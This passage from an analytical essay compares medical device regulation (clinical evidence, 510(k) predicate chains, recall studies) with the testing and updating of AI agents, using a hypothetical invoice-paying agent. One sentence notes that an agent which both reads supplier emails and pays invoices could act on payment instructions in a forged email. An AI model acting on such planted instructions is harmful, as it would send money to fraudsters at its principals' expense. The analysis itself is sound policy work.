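Most earlier researchers had concluded the opposite, because they started from a list of recalls and asked which route the devices had taken. In one such study, which *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* summarises, 80 of 113 high-risk recalls (71%) involved devices with 510(k) clearance. But about 99% of new devices on the two routes come through 510(k), so if the routes were equally risky, 510(k) devices should have accounted for nearly all the recalls. A more recent finding has the same weakness. Cardiovascular Business' *Most recalled cardiovascular devices gained FDA approval* reports that most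 devices in Class I recalls never had to undergo clinical testing, but the same is true of most devices that stayed on the market.

Dubin and colleagues may have overstated the difference because of how they counted devices. A manufacturer that makes a significant change to a 510(k) device needs a new clearance, and the study counted the result as a new device. The FDA handles changes to a PMA device as supplements to the original approval and lists any recall they cause under the original number. Earlier studies found medians of 6.5 to 50 supplements per device, so one PMA "device" can be a long series of versions, any of which may lead to a recall.

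None of this shows that clinical trials make devices more dangerous. Pacemakers need PMA because a faulty one can kill, while a powered wheelchair can go through 510(k). PMA devices also get more scrutiny after approval, so their faults are more likely to be found. Researchers have to compare devices with similar risks to find out how evidence before approval affects recalls.

### Strong and weak evidence on the strictest route

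*Premarket clinical evidence strength and recalls of high-risk therapeutic medical devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) compared 193 PMA devices with one another, all approved from 2014 to 2023, and tracked recalls up to July 2025. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) reports that 68 of the devices (35.2%) had a serious recall and 20 (10.4%) had at least one Class I recall. The median time from approval to recall was 2.6 years.

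Devices with a stronger main clinical study did seem less likely to have a Class I recall, the most serious kind. These recalls later affected 33.3% of devices whose study followed a single group of patients without a comparison group, 12.4% of those whose study compared a single group with patients from outside the study period, and 6.3% of those whose study followed a control group at the same time.

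This is the study's best support for demanding stronger evidence, but it is fairly weak. Only 20 devices had a Class I recall, so a few more or fewer could change the percentages a lot. The researchers also compared many features, so some differences of this size will turn up by chance. A manufacturer may have skipped the control group because the patients were too ill for one, in which case the device was riskier to begin with. Life-supporting devices had Class I recalls far more often than others (23.3% against 4.5%). Study design did not predict serious recalls in general, and neither did most other features a reviewer could have seen before approval.

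A requirement to carry out a further study after approval did predict serious recalls. Of the devices with such a requirement, 40.0% had a serious recall, compared with 22.6% of the rest. This is probably because the FDA asked for further studies where it already had doubts, and the studies then found problems that would otherwise have taken longer to notice.

The causes of the recalls are more informative than the predictors. About 72% of recalls had causes that dated from before the device went on sale, most often in its design, and only about 11% had causes that arose afterwards. Most of the faults were therefore present when the FDA approved the device, but the main studies had typically followed patients for only six to nine months. A study that short will not catch a part that wears out after two years, however many patients take part. The invoice agent could have the same problem,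 because a one-month trial in May would include none of the corrections and rushed payments that come with the end of the financial year.

### AI-enabled devices

AI devices are closer to agents, and nearly all of them took the 510(k) route, so comparisons among them are less affected by differences between routes. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 of these devices with the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) had been recalled, several more than once, for a total of 182 recall events. Of those events, 43.4% came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

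Counting recall events gives extra weight to devices recalled many times. When each device is counted once, about 3.4% had a recall within one year and 8.2% within five, so about two-fifths of the five-year risk fell in the first year. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the 182 events, and a better study before clearance might have found these faults.

Lee and colleagues used the FDA's public summaries to sort the devices by whether the manufacturer had validated them clinically. After adjustment for specialty, clearance year and type of company, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). For example, if 4% of validated devices were recalled, about 10% of otherwise similar devices without validation would be. Among recalled devices, those without validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared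 with 1.9 for those validated on stored data and 2.0 for those validated in a prospective trial. Prospective trials, which are more expensive, therefore showed no advantage on this measure, but with only 60 recalled devices the comparison is weak evidence.

The analysis did not adjust for how widely hospitals used each device, which could distort the odds ratio for validation. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events, and their devices had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. Lee and colleagues suspect that investors push these companies to launch too early. But large companies may simply sell to more hospitals, and more users find more faults. The study also left out software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls. In *PROACTIVE-AI*, a tool that predicts recalls of AI devices, the number of patients in clinical trials was the strongest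 predictor, but its developers built it on the same dataset, so it does not confirm the finding independently.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices from the same FDA list, 43 of which had been recalled by August 2024. Before adjustment for other differences between devices, those without a clinical study were again recalled more often, at about three times the rate of those with one. Ren and colleagues then built a statistical model to separate the effect of having a clinical study from those other differences. The last column of the table gives the model's estimates for a typical radiology device that combines software with hardware and has no reported safety problems.

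| Clinical performance study | Devices | Devices with a recall | Crude recall rate | Estimated one-year risk for a typical device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| None | 218 | 17 | 7.8% | 4.9% |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 | 7.2% | 5.4% |

Most of the difference disappears in the model. Devices with missing study information had an estimated 1.39 times the hazard of devices with a study, with a 95% interval of 0.84 to 3.52. Because the interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no effect. Ren and colleagues nevertheless conclude in their summary that missing information increased the likelihood of recall, because they counted an 80% probability of higher risk as sufficient evidence.

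Hardware was a much stronger predictor. Among devices that combined software with equipment, 12.1% had a recall, compared with 2.1% of software sold by itself. However, the model may understate the effect of a clinical study because it adjusts for safety problems reported after launch. If a missing study leads to such problems, and they lead to a recall, the adjustment hides some of the study's effect. The method is also designed to shrink uncertain effects towards zero. The true effect could therefore be larger than the adjusted figure, but 43 recalled devices are too few to tell.

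Problems of use, in which people did not use the device as its manufacturer expected, stood out among the reported faults. Twelve of the 31 devices with such reports were recalled (39%), compared with 3.6% of the others, although the interval around the adjusted estimate again just includes no effect (3.33, with an interval from 0.97 to 10.71). Testing software on stored scans will not reveal this kind of problem. Similarly, staff in an accounts department might start forwarding expense claims and contracts to an agent built only for invoices, and tests on invoices would not show how the agent handles those other documents.

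Hardly any AI device has the strongest kind of evidence, so neither study can show whether such evidence reduces recalls. Of the 1,357 devices that Abulibdeh, Lunde and colleagues reviewed, only 3 had studies of patient-centred outcomes such as deaths. Another measure, registered trials, covered 34 devices, but 28 of the trials mainly measured diagnostic accuracy or some other substitute for patients' health. Even if trials did nothing to prevent recalls, one would expect only about two recalls among 34 devices and probably none among three, at the rate that Lee and colleagues found. Abulibdeh and colleagues caution that a lack of published evidence doesn't prove that oversight was poor, since some of the FDA's monitoring is not public.

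### Why recalls are an imperfect measure

Because a recall depends on someone noticing the fault, close monitoring can make safer devices look worse. Suppose 10% of the devices in one group have a serious fault and close monitoring finds 90% of those faults, while 20% of the devices in a second group have a serious fault and users notice only 30% of them. The first group would have a recall rate of 9% and the second a rate of 6%, although serious faults are twice as common in the second. Reports of faults can also arrive late, and a widely used device generates more of them.

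Some harmful products are never recalled. Dubin and colleagues cite Essure, a sterilisation implant that Bayer withdrew from the market without a formal recall. Another example is the power morcellator, a surgical tool that can spread cancerous cells inside the abdomen. The FDA published warnings about it, but there was no formal recall.

The class of a recall is also an unreliable guide to total harm. DePuy's ASR metal hip had only a Class II recall, yet Dubin and colleagues judge that it harmed public health far more than a surgical stapler from the same year that had a Class I recall.

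Clinical trials could not have prevented every recall. In the study by Mooghali and colleagues, 18.6% of recalls came from problems with process control, meaning how the manufacturer made the device. A trial can show that a design works, but it can't detect a bad batch made three years later. Software has fewer bad batches, but a company can still install a well-tested agent with the wrong permissions.

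Faster review is hard to judge from recalls for similar reasons. Stanford Law School's *The Growing Use of the FDA Breakthrough Devices Program and Recalls* reports that 17 of the 160 devices authorised under a fast-track programme had been recalled by mid-2025. It also cites earlier research in which devices given priority review were recalled sooner and more often than those given standard review. The quicker review may have let faults through, but the fast-track programme is for new treatments of serious conditions, and such devices would probably have had more recalls under any review.

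### Comparing regulators

Europe and the United States have long applied different rules to similar devices, so the effect of the rules can be examined more directly. In the period researchers have studied, private bodies in Europe certified that a high-risk device was safe and performed as intended, while the FDA also asked for evidence that it was effective. *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016) examined 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that Europe approved between 2005 and 2010. By January 2016, 27% of those approved first in Europe had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14% of those approved first in the United States. After adjustment for therapeutic area, company size and other factors, the hazard of an alert or recall was 2.9 times as high for the Europe-first devices (95% confidence interval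 1.4 to 6.2).

This is better evidence for strict review than the comparison between PMA and 510(k), because it doesn't compare pacemakers with wheelchairs. But companies chose where to launch, and may have taken their less certain products to Europe. Of the 232 Europe-first devices, 103 had no American approval. The sample also includes only devices that reached Europe, so the American total omits any that American patients received first and that failed before their European launch. The rules did not always differ much in practice either. TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* reports that American approval typically came 36 months after European approval for devices that needed a new PMA, but only one month after for 510(k) devices.

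American regulators still benefit from the difference. According to *Market of First Launch for High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices*, 184 of 230 high-risk devices that the FDA approved from 2013 to 2023 went on sale in another country first. Mooghali and colleagues studied devices from almost the same period, so most of those devices had probably been used abroad before American approval. More than a third of the devices in their study still had a serious recall.

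*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) examines what happened when the FDA relaxed its rules, by comparing types of device that it moved to a lower class with similar types that it did not move. After moves from Class III to Class II, which removed the need for PMA, there was no consistent, statistically significant change in serious injuries and deaths, although the preferred estimate suggests a rise in hospitalisations. Patent filings and new submissions to the FDA rose by 140–315%. After moves from Class II to Class I, hospitalisations fell by 61–71%. Rogers attributes this mainly to lawsuits, because manufacturers lost a legal defence that clearance had given them and so had more reason to make their products safe.

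Changes in reporting may explain part of the apparent fall in injuries. In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, a critique of an earlier version of Rogers's paper, Fiedler points out that the FDA's injury database began to include reports from hospitals in 1991 and from manufacturers in 1996, around the time of many of the moves to Class I. Rogers replies that the FDA strictly enforces the reporting of serious events, and that a later round of deregulation in 2015, when manufacturers had no such legal defence to lose, brought no similar improvement.

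Even if Rogers is right, the result applies to products that people already understand well. The FDA moves a type of device out of Class III only when it thinks lighter rules are enough. Rogers also estimates that the move tends to make a type of device safer only once that type is about 30 years old, and AI agents are much newer than that.

### How much testing is worth the wait

Any gain in safety from stricter review has to be weighed against the harm from delay. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, tried to measure both for coronary stents, the small tubes that hold open a narrowed heart artery. They used monthly records of which stents hospitals bought in Europe and the United States from 2004 to 2013. European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average, and American doctors from 11. When a stent reached both markets, Europeans had it ten months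 earlier. But researchers had published a clinical trial for only 20% of the stents sold solely in Europe, compared with 85% of those with FDA approval, and the American trials were larger, averaging 1,313 patients instead of 280.

Larger trials are more likely to include cases of rare harms. If a stent caused a particular complication in one patient in 1,000, a trial of 280 patients would have about a 24% chance of including at least one case, and a trial of 1,313 would have about a 73% chance.

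Some stents were on sale in Europe while their manufacturers were still testing them for the FDA. As the trials went on, European doctors' use of these stents rose on average and fluctuated less, which suggests that doctors were learning which ones worked. Stents without an American trial showed neither pattern. Grennan and Town conclude that doctors learned a good deal from the trials and almost nothing from ordinary use. They find this unsurprising, since nobody systematically recorded which stent each patient received and what happened afterwards.

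They then estimated that total surplus, meaning the benefit to patients and manufacturers after costs, would be highest if trials ran 16–17 months longer than Europe required. American policy was statistically indistinguishable from that optimum. Europe could have gained 4–6% in surplus by testing more, or less than half as much once they accounted for what Europe already learned from American trials.

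The optimum depended heavily on two conditions, both of which bear on agents:

- If the quality of new stents had been half as uncertain, extra testing would have been worth almost nothing. If it had been twice as uncertain, the best extra trial would have lasted 18–19 months and the gain would have been 10–13%.
- If each month of trials had taught five times as much, the best extra trial would have been shorter, at 9–11 months, and the gain more than twice as large.

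Monitoring could also change how much testing should be required before sale. If doctors had learned as much from ordinary use as from trials, at no extra cost, the best policy in the model would have required no American-style trials before sale, and surplus would have risen by up to 18%. That supports early release in principle, but Grennan and Town estimated that doctors learned almost nothing from use. They also warn against applying their figures to other products. Heart specialists are unusually well-informed buyers, and the study could not examine weaker safety rules because both regions required evidence of safety. Grennan and Town did not use recalls to measure quality, because recalls are rare and reveal little about how well a product normally performs.

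### A trial for the invoice agent

The device studies give moderate support for requiring evidence from use before a high-risk agent goes live, and stronger support for including a control group in the trial. They do not support ending monitoring after approval, because many PMA devices later had serious recalls.

Controlled trials are much easier to run for the invoice agent than for a stent. The company could randomly assign half of each day's 10,000 invoices to the agent and half to the clerks. If the clerks get 20 in 10,000 wrong and the agent gets ten, then in one day the clerks would make about ten mistakes and the agent about five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After ten days the totals would be about 100 and 50, and the difference would be roughly four times the typical chance variation. Without the control group, the company would know only that the agent had made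 50 mistakes, and might not know whether the clerks would have made more.

Accountants would have to work out the right answer for each payment, including those that looked fine, and some mistakes would emerge only when a supplier complained weeks later. Ten days would also be too short to cover the year-end rush, or for fraudsters to learn what the agent accepts.

The company could therefore keep a small control group after approval by continuing to send a random 2% of invoices to clerks. The clerks would process about 6,000 invoices a month and make about 12 mistakes. The comparison would be too rough to detect a small decline in the agent's work, but it would show if the agent had become several times worse than the clerks, as long as accountants kept checking a large enough sample of the agent's payments.

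## What happened when devices were cleared by comparison with earlier devices

Few device manufacturers run a controlled trial, because most can use 510(k) clearance instead, in which the FDA compares a new device with an earlier one, called the predicate. When the predicate was also cleared this way, the devices form a predicate chain, each cleared by comparison with the one before. The developer of an AI agent could ask for similar treatment, arguing that its agent closely resembles one that companies already use.

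### How a chain forms

The chains of comparison began in 1976, when Congress let existing devices stay on the market because it could not remove them all while the FDA reviewed them. To keep the makers of those devices from having a monopoly, Congress also admitted new devices that were substantially equivalent to the existing ones. Since 1990 the law has expressly allowed comparison with devices that arrived after 1976, so each newly cleared device can serve as the next one's predicate.

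Suppose a company was selling a hip joint in 1975. A second company makes a version with a larger head and compares it with the first. A third company changes the coating and compares its hip with the second. Even if the FDA judges both comparisons correctly, it learns only that each new hip is about as safe as the one before it, and nobody has established how safe the first one was.

Most real chains have this gap. *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), the Institute of Medicine's review of the 510(k) route for the FDA, found that nobody had systematically assessed the individual devices on sale before 1976. Advisory panels had considered the risks of each type of device in order to classify it, but they did not examine particular products. Some predicates have stronger support because they came through PMA or the De Novo route, but most either date from before 1976 or reached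 the market by comparison themselves.

The institute's committee concluded that the 510(k) process cannot become an evaluation of safety and effectiveness as long as a manufacturer can pass by matching any previously cleared device. It advised Congress to replace the process, which Congress has not done. The committee did not believe unsafe devices were causing a public-health crisis, and it thought decades of use gave some confidence in older devices. But it found the data on devices in use too poor to support firm conclusions either way.

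New technology rarely stops a device from passing. In fiscal years 2005 to 2007, about 15% of the Class II and Class III submissions that the FDA decided had new technological characteristics, and the agency found 99.5% of those equivalent. (The figure leaves out any submissions that manufacturers withdrew.)

A lawsuit over a pacemaker established the limits of equivalence in law. In November 1982 the FDA cleared Medtronic's pacemaker lead, the wire that carries the signal to the heart, because the company had shown that it was equivalent to devices sold before 1976. Lora Lohr received one in 1987. Her pacemaker failed three years later and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought a defect in the lead was the likely cause.

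Medtronic argued that the federal clearance process protected it from Lohr's claim of negligent design. In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court rejected that argument and agreed with the lower court that the process is "focused on equivalence, not safety". The FDA had warned Medtronic in a letter not to present the clearance as official approval. According to figures from the 1980s that the court cited, the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing a premarket approval application and 20 hours reviewing a 510(k) notification, which compares a device with an earlier one.

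### How far a chain can drift

Suppose an implant works in 95% of patients, and each new version is allowed to be up to 2 percentage points worse than the one before it. After seven new versions, the success rate could be as low as 95 − (7 × 2) = 81%, even though every version passed its comparison.

The law requires a new device to be as safe and effective as its predicate, the earlier device it is compared with, but no test can show that two devices are exactly equal. If a manufacturer tried each of two implants on 1,000 patients, a standard statistical test would miss a real fall in the success rate from 95% to 93% about half the time, and manufacturers rarely need any patient data for a 510(k). A small loss can therefore go unnoticed, and the next manufacturer can use the worse device as its predicate.

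A fall of 14 points is the worst case, because a new version can also be better than the old one. If each step were equally likely to add or subtract 2 points, all seven steps would subtract points in only one chain in 128, and a typical chain would end about 5 points above or below where it began. Real devices should do better, since engineers try to fix known faults and doctors stop using products that disappoint them. But the manufacturer chooses the predicate and may choose one that is easy to match.

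### Surgical meshes

Surgeons use mesh to support weak tissue, for example in hernia repairs. Zargar and Carr (2018), in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, traced the ancestry of 77 meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015. For 74 of them, there was public information about their predicates, the earlier devices they were compared with. A mesh typically cited one predicate, which had predicates of its own. The median mesh had 33 ancestors over about seven generations, and one mesh had 165. The true numbers are higher because some chains ended at a device whose predicates were not public.

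The chains that Zargar and Carr could follow to the end led back to only six meshes from before 1976. One, Mersilene, had 183 descendants. Zargar and Carr found no public clinical data for any of the 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants. The public summaries for three of the 11 mentioned laboratory tests without giving the results.

Manufacturers later recalled three of the ancestral meshes because flaws in design or materials had seriously harmed patients. Twelve of the 74 new meshes (16%) descended from at least one of the three, on average only three generations back. The recalled meshes had been on sale for three to five years before the recalls. A new mesh typically cites a predicate that is about four and a half years old, so other manufacturers can copy a design before its faults become known.

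A device cleared by comparison with a flawed one does not always have the same flaw. One of the recalled meshes, the Composix Kugel, contained a plastic ring that could break inside the body, and a later mesh without the ring would not have that fault. Zargar and Carr acknowledge that it is hard to measure how many flaws carry over from earlier devices to later ones.

The FDA eventually demanded direct evidence for one use of mesh, repairing pelvic organ prolapse through the vagina. In 2016 it moved these meshes into Class III, which required manufacturers to apply for premarket approval (PMA). In 2019 it ordered the remaining manufacturers to stop selling them because the companies had not shown reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness.

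### A metal hip and a surgical robot

DePuy's ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip, had an even more complicated ancestry. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced it through 95 devices over more than five decades. Metal-on-metal hips were Class III devices, which Congress had always intended to go through PMA. But the FDA could clear them by comparison until it wrote the necessary rules, and at the end of 2012 it still had not finished the rules for 19 types of device.

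The FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL hip in July 2008 without a clinical study. Two months later, Australia's joint registry reported that patients with this hip needed repeat surgery unusually often. DePuy withdrew the hip in Australia in 2009, citing declining demand. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales reported a repeat surgery rate of about 13% within five years, more than four times the rate for hip replacements in general. DePuy recalled the hip worldwide that year.

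The ASR XL's chain of earlier devices ended in three artificial hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. According to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), their makers had discontinued all three long before 2008 because so many patients needed another operation. The ASR XL also relied on what researchers call a split predicate. Three of its main features each matched a feature of some earlier device, but no earlier device had combined all three.

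An AI agent could present the same problem. One company's agent might safely read suppliers' emails, and another's might safely pay invoices. A new agent that did both could act on payment instructions in a forged email, and comparing it with either earlier agent would not reveal that risk.

Ardaugh and colleagues argue that a clinical trial might have revealed the ASR hip implant's high failure rate, which was visible in the Australian registry after nine months. The FDA began requiring premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hips in 2016.

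Small differences between each device and its predicate can also add up over repeated clearances, until the latest device may bear no resemblance to the first. This is called predicate creep. In *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023) looked for it in the ancestry of the da Vinci Si, a robot for keyhole surgery that the FDA cleared in 2009. They used the FDA's product codes, which group devices with the same purpose and technology, so a change of code between a device and its predicate suggests a large difference. The 50 devices in the robot's ancestry had 15 different codes and included freezing probes, an operating-table accessory and a surgical sponge.

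A change of code only suggests where to look, and it doesn't make the robot dangerous. Lefkovich and Rothenberg list 24 recalls of the da Vinci Si, none in Class I. They also think the manufacturer probably supplied extra tests for the first da Vinci. But a comparison with forceps and other hand-held instruments reveals little about the faults caused by putting a computer between the surgeon and the patient.

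### AI devices with predicates that had no AI

*FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger, 2023) traced the chains of earlier devices, called predicates, that served as comparisons for AI devices the FDA cleared from 2019 to 2021. More than a third of the AI devices had an immediate predicate that didn't use AI. Where the earlier devices did use AI, its task often changed along the chain, especially in radiology.

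The pattern was similar for devices cleared in 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 141 different main predicates, of which 91 used AI and 50 did not. Only four had come through the De Novo route, and the FDA had cleared the other 137 by comparison with even earlier devices.

Matching an average score is especially weak evidence that a trained model is as safe as an earlier device. Suppose an older program and a new one each find 95 of 100 tumours. The older program might miss five tiny tumours that doctors would also miss, while the new one might miss five large tumours in patients whose scans look unlike its training data. The new program would then be more dangerous despite having the same score.

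Devices cleared by comparison with the same earlier device can also differ from each other. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of AI that analyses plaque in the heart's arteries, warns that clearance does not establish that current devices give comparable results.

There is little sign so far that the gaps in these chains have caused widespread harm. Muehlematter and colleagues found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI itself. But the devices had been on sale for at most a few years, and the mesh recalls took up to five years.

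### Whether recalled predicates lead to more recalls

Case histories can't show how common these problems are, but two studies that *JAMA* published on 10 January 2023 examined larger numbers of devices. Kadakia and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, started with 156 devices cleared through 510(k) that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. They could identify predicates for 127 of these devices, 56 of which (44.1%) had a predicate with a Class I recall of its own.

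We can't conclude much from that percentage without knowing how many unrecalled devices also have such predicates. Kadakia and colleagues also examined later devices that had used the recalled devices as predicates. Of the 156 recalled devices, 104 had served as predicates for 265 later ones. The researchers compared later devices like these with devices cleared using matched predicates. Those with a recalled predicate were 6.40 times as likely to have a Class I recall themselves (95% confidence interval 3.59 to 11.40).

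Matching removes some explanations. If researchers compare a recalled infusion pump with another infusion pump, the difference can't arise merely because pumps are riskier than thermometers. But they can match only on what they can observe, and several other explanations may remain:

- A manufacturer may cite its own earlier model, and poor quality control could cause faults in both.
- Hospitals may use some families of devices much more than others, which gives them more chances to find faults.
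- After one recall, the manufacturer and the FDA may watch related devices more closely.
- Two generations may share a faulty part, in which case the comparison with the predicate did help the fault to spread.

Only the last of these is a failure of the predicate system. If poor quality control were the main cause, banning recalled predicates would do little good, because the manufacturer could cite a different predicate and sell the same product.

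Everhart, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, examined 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared from 2003 to 2018. By the end of 2020, 4,007 of them (11.4%) had a Class I or Class II recall. The table lists the submission features associated with a higher or lower chance of recall. A standard deviation measures how much a feature typically varies between devices.

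| Feature of the submission | Change in the chance of a recall | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more predicates under recall, compared with none | 9.31 percentage points higher | 2.84 to 15.77 |
| One standard deviation more predicates | 1.25 points higher | 0.62 to 1.87 |
| Newest predicate one standard deviation older | 0.78 points lower | 0.30 to 1.29 |

The first effect is large but applies to few devices. Only 0.8% of the sample, or about 280 devices, cited three or more predicates under recall. Even if those predicates caused the whole difference, they would account for about 26 of the 4,007 recalls.

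The University of Minnesota's *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* suggests why the other two features matter. People have had less time to discover the faults of a newer predicate, and a device that combines features of several predicates may behave in ways that none of them did. The finding on age raises a problem for the FDA's November 2018 proposal to discourage the use of predicates more than ten years old, because newer predicates, though they may be better designed, have shorter records.

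The evidence for AI devices is similar but weaker. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, used a language model to extract information from the public summaries of 1,227 devices. Devices whose main predicate had a history of recalls had 6.49 times the hazard of a first report of a malfunction, injury or death. Devices with clinical testing had 0.43 times the hazard of those without it. Li and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. Reports of malfunctions, injuries and deaths are incomplete, and the language model's extractions matched those of human readers only about 80% of the time on most features.

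None of these studies measured the length of the chains, so they cannot show whether a seventh-generation device is riskier than a second-generation one. Recalled designs also do not always survive in later products. Pai and Mordaunt found that every current device for delivering nitric oxide to patients descends from one that was recalled for design flaws. But they found little in common between the official descriptions of recalled insulin pumps and those of pumps still on sale. This comparison is crude, because two pumps can share a faulty valve that appears in neither description.

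Industry replies that a recall often ends with a repaired product. Schmitt (2023), in *Expert*, interviewed Eric Henry, who advises on regulatory compliance at the law firm King & Spalding. Henry said that companies correct their products all the time and that a corrected product is a legitimate predicate. He added that a Class I recall may result from a later change to the predicate, which devices cleared by comparison with it do not necessarily share. He did not see the studies as an indictment of the whole programme, but he called them a warning shot and advised manufacturers to monitor the earlier devices in their predicate chains.

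Henry's objection is a good argument against automatically banning predicates with a recall, but a weaker one against asking manufacturers for an explanation. A manufacturer that knows the predicate's fault is gone should be able to show why its own device doesn't have it. Manufacturers do not currently have to disclose that a predicate is under recall. Everhart and colleagues propose requiring them to disclose it and explain why the same concern doesn't apply to the new device.

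### Attempts at reform

The FDA has little power to reject a predicate with a bad record. A device remains eligible unless the agency formally removes it from the market or a court finds that it breaks certain rules. Nearly all recalls are voluntary, and a voluntary recall does not disqualify a device. The head of the FDA's device centre complained about this in 2012. Congress passed a law that year with some relevant provisions, but according to RAPS, they were less direct than the change Representative Ed Markey and other advocates had wanted.

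In September 2023 the FDA tried to change manufacturers' habits with a draft guidance document, the FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device*. As Lockwood, in *FDA new guidance for predicate devices*, summarises it, a manufacturer should look for a predicate that has these four qualities:

- The predicate reached the market on the basis of well-established test methods.
- It performs as safely and as well as expected, or better.
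- It has no known safety problems of certain kinds related to its design or use.
- It has had no recall related to its design.

The advice would not be binding even in final form, but BioWorld suggested that industry might see it as an attempt to limit which predicates manufacturers can cite. The FDA has been slow to finish it. In early 2026 the document was on the agency's "Under Construction List", which is separate from its two lists of priority guidance.

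The European Union may move the other way under changes to its medical device rules that the European Commission proposed in December 2025. Hoogervorst, Nelissen and colleagues (2026), in *How to Make Medical Device Registry Data Fit for Purpose*, warn that the proposal would encourage manufacturers to rely on data from similar devices, so a new high-risk implant could reach patients without clinical evidence of its own. The proposal would also end periodic reassessment of devices in all but exceptional cases. Europe would then have less evidence at the start of a chain of comparisons and fewer chances to notice problems later.

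Supporters of the reform point to the drawbacks of the present rules. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, report that manufacturers have delayed new products and stopped selling others in Europe, including devices for rare conditions. (Cobbaert works for Philips, a device manufacturer.) They consider the reform generally well targeted but accept that looser requirements raise legitimate doubts about whether the evidence required would be enough to protect patients, particularly from higher-risk AI devices. As of late August 2026, the proposal was still under negotiation, and a committee of the European Parliament had drafted amendments.

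### What would make a chain safer

The first device in a chain of comparisons should have direct evidence that it is safe and effective, as a De Novo or PMA device does. The old metal hips show that a long time on the market is a poor substitute, since their makers had already abandoned them. For AI agents, the first in the chain would be an agent that had gone through a controlled trial in real use, because popularity with customers is not evidence that an agent is safe.

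Each change should also be small, and someone should measure its effect. Frequent changes are linked to recalls even under premarket approval (PMA), the strictest route. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* reports that each additional supplement a year, on average, was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall among PMA devices. Hoogervorst and colleagues suggest using registries, which record how implants perform in patients, to predict the effect of a small change and show how much uncertainty remains. The registry has to record each variant separately because good results from a popular version can hide bad results from a rare one.

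The best protection against drift is to compare each new device with the first one in the chain as well as with its predicate. For example, regulators could require that no version be more than 2 points worse than the original, however many generations separate them. This works only while the original remains a sensible standard. Comparing a surgical robot with a pair of forceps is not useful, so a chain also needs a limit on its length, after which the manufacturer must provide direct evidence again. If each step may lose up to 2 points, a limit of three steps would cap the fall at 6 points. Nobody has tested which limit would be best, but it should probably be shorter for devices whose faults take years to appear.

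Regulators should stop accepting failed devices as predicates and check the devices that already descend from them. Barring a recalled mesh from future comparisons would not help patients who already have one of its descendants. When a manufacturer recalls a device for a design flaw, the makers of its descendants should have to show that their own products do not share it. That requires a complete public record of every chain of predicates. Ardaugh and colleagues had to use freedom-of-information requests to trace the chain for a single hip implant, and Zargar and Carr found 128 cases in which the public files did not identify a mesh's predicates.

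## When an updated agent may rely on its predecessor's tests

The maker of a new surgical mesh typically cites an earlier device, about four and a half years old, as its predicate, but an AI agent may have a new version every week. The agent's developer can change almost any part of it, and the company that supplies the foundation model can update that model without asking anyone. None of these changes requires a new product name. GPT-4o, a model in OpenAI's ChatGPT chatbot, kept its name through five major updates in about a year (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025).

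If the invoice agent's model, instructions, tools, permissions and supplier each accounted for one change a month, the agent would change more than once a week on average. Rerunning old test cases is easy, but preparing new ones takes work, so the developer has good reason to rely partly on earlier results.

How far an updated agent can rely on its predecessor's tests depends on the change. Correcting a spelling mistake in the agent's emails should hardly matter. Raising its payment limit makes each mistake more expensive, so the old results would still be accurate but would no longer justify deploying the agent.

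### The EU's rule on "similarly safe or safer" models

The European Union already lets AI developers argue by comparison. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. The safety chapter covers large-scale dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, and according to the European Commission, it matters only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. The safety chapter could therefore apply to the maker of the model inside the invoice agent, but not to the company that built the agent.

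Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, one risk at a time. The reference model must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code's publication, or it has completed the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
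- The developer knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code presumes this for a developer's own models.
- There is no other reasonable ground for thinking that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three more:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The developer may disregard a minor increase that does not materially raise the risk.
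- No known difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards, and no other reason, suggests a materially higher risk.

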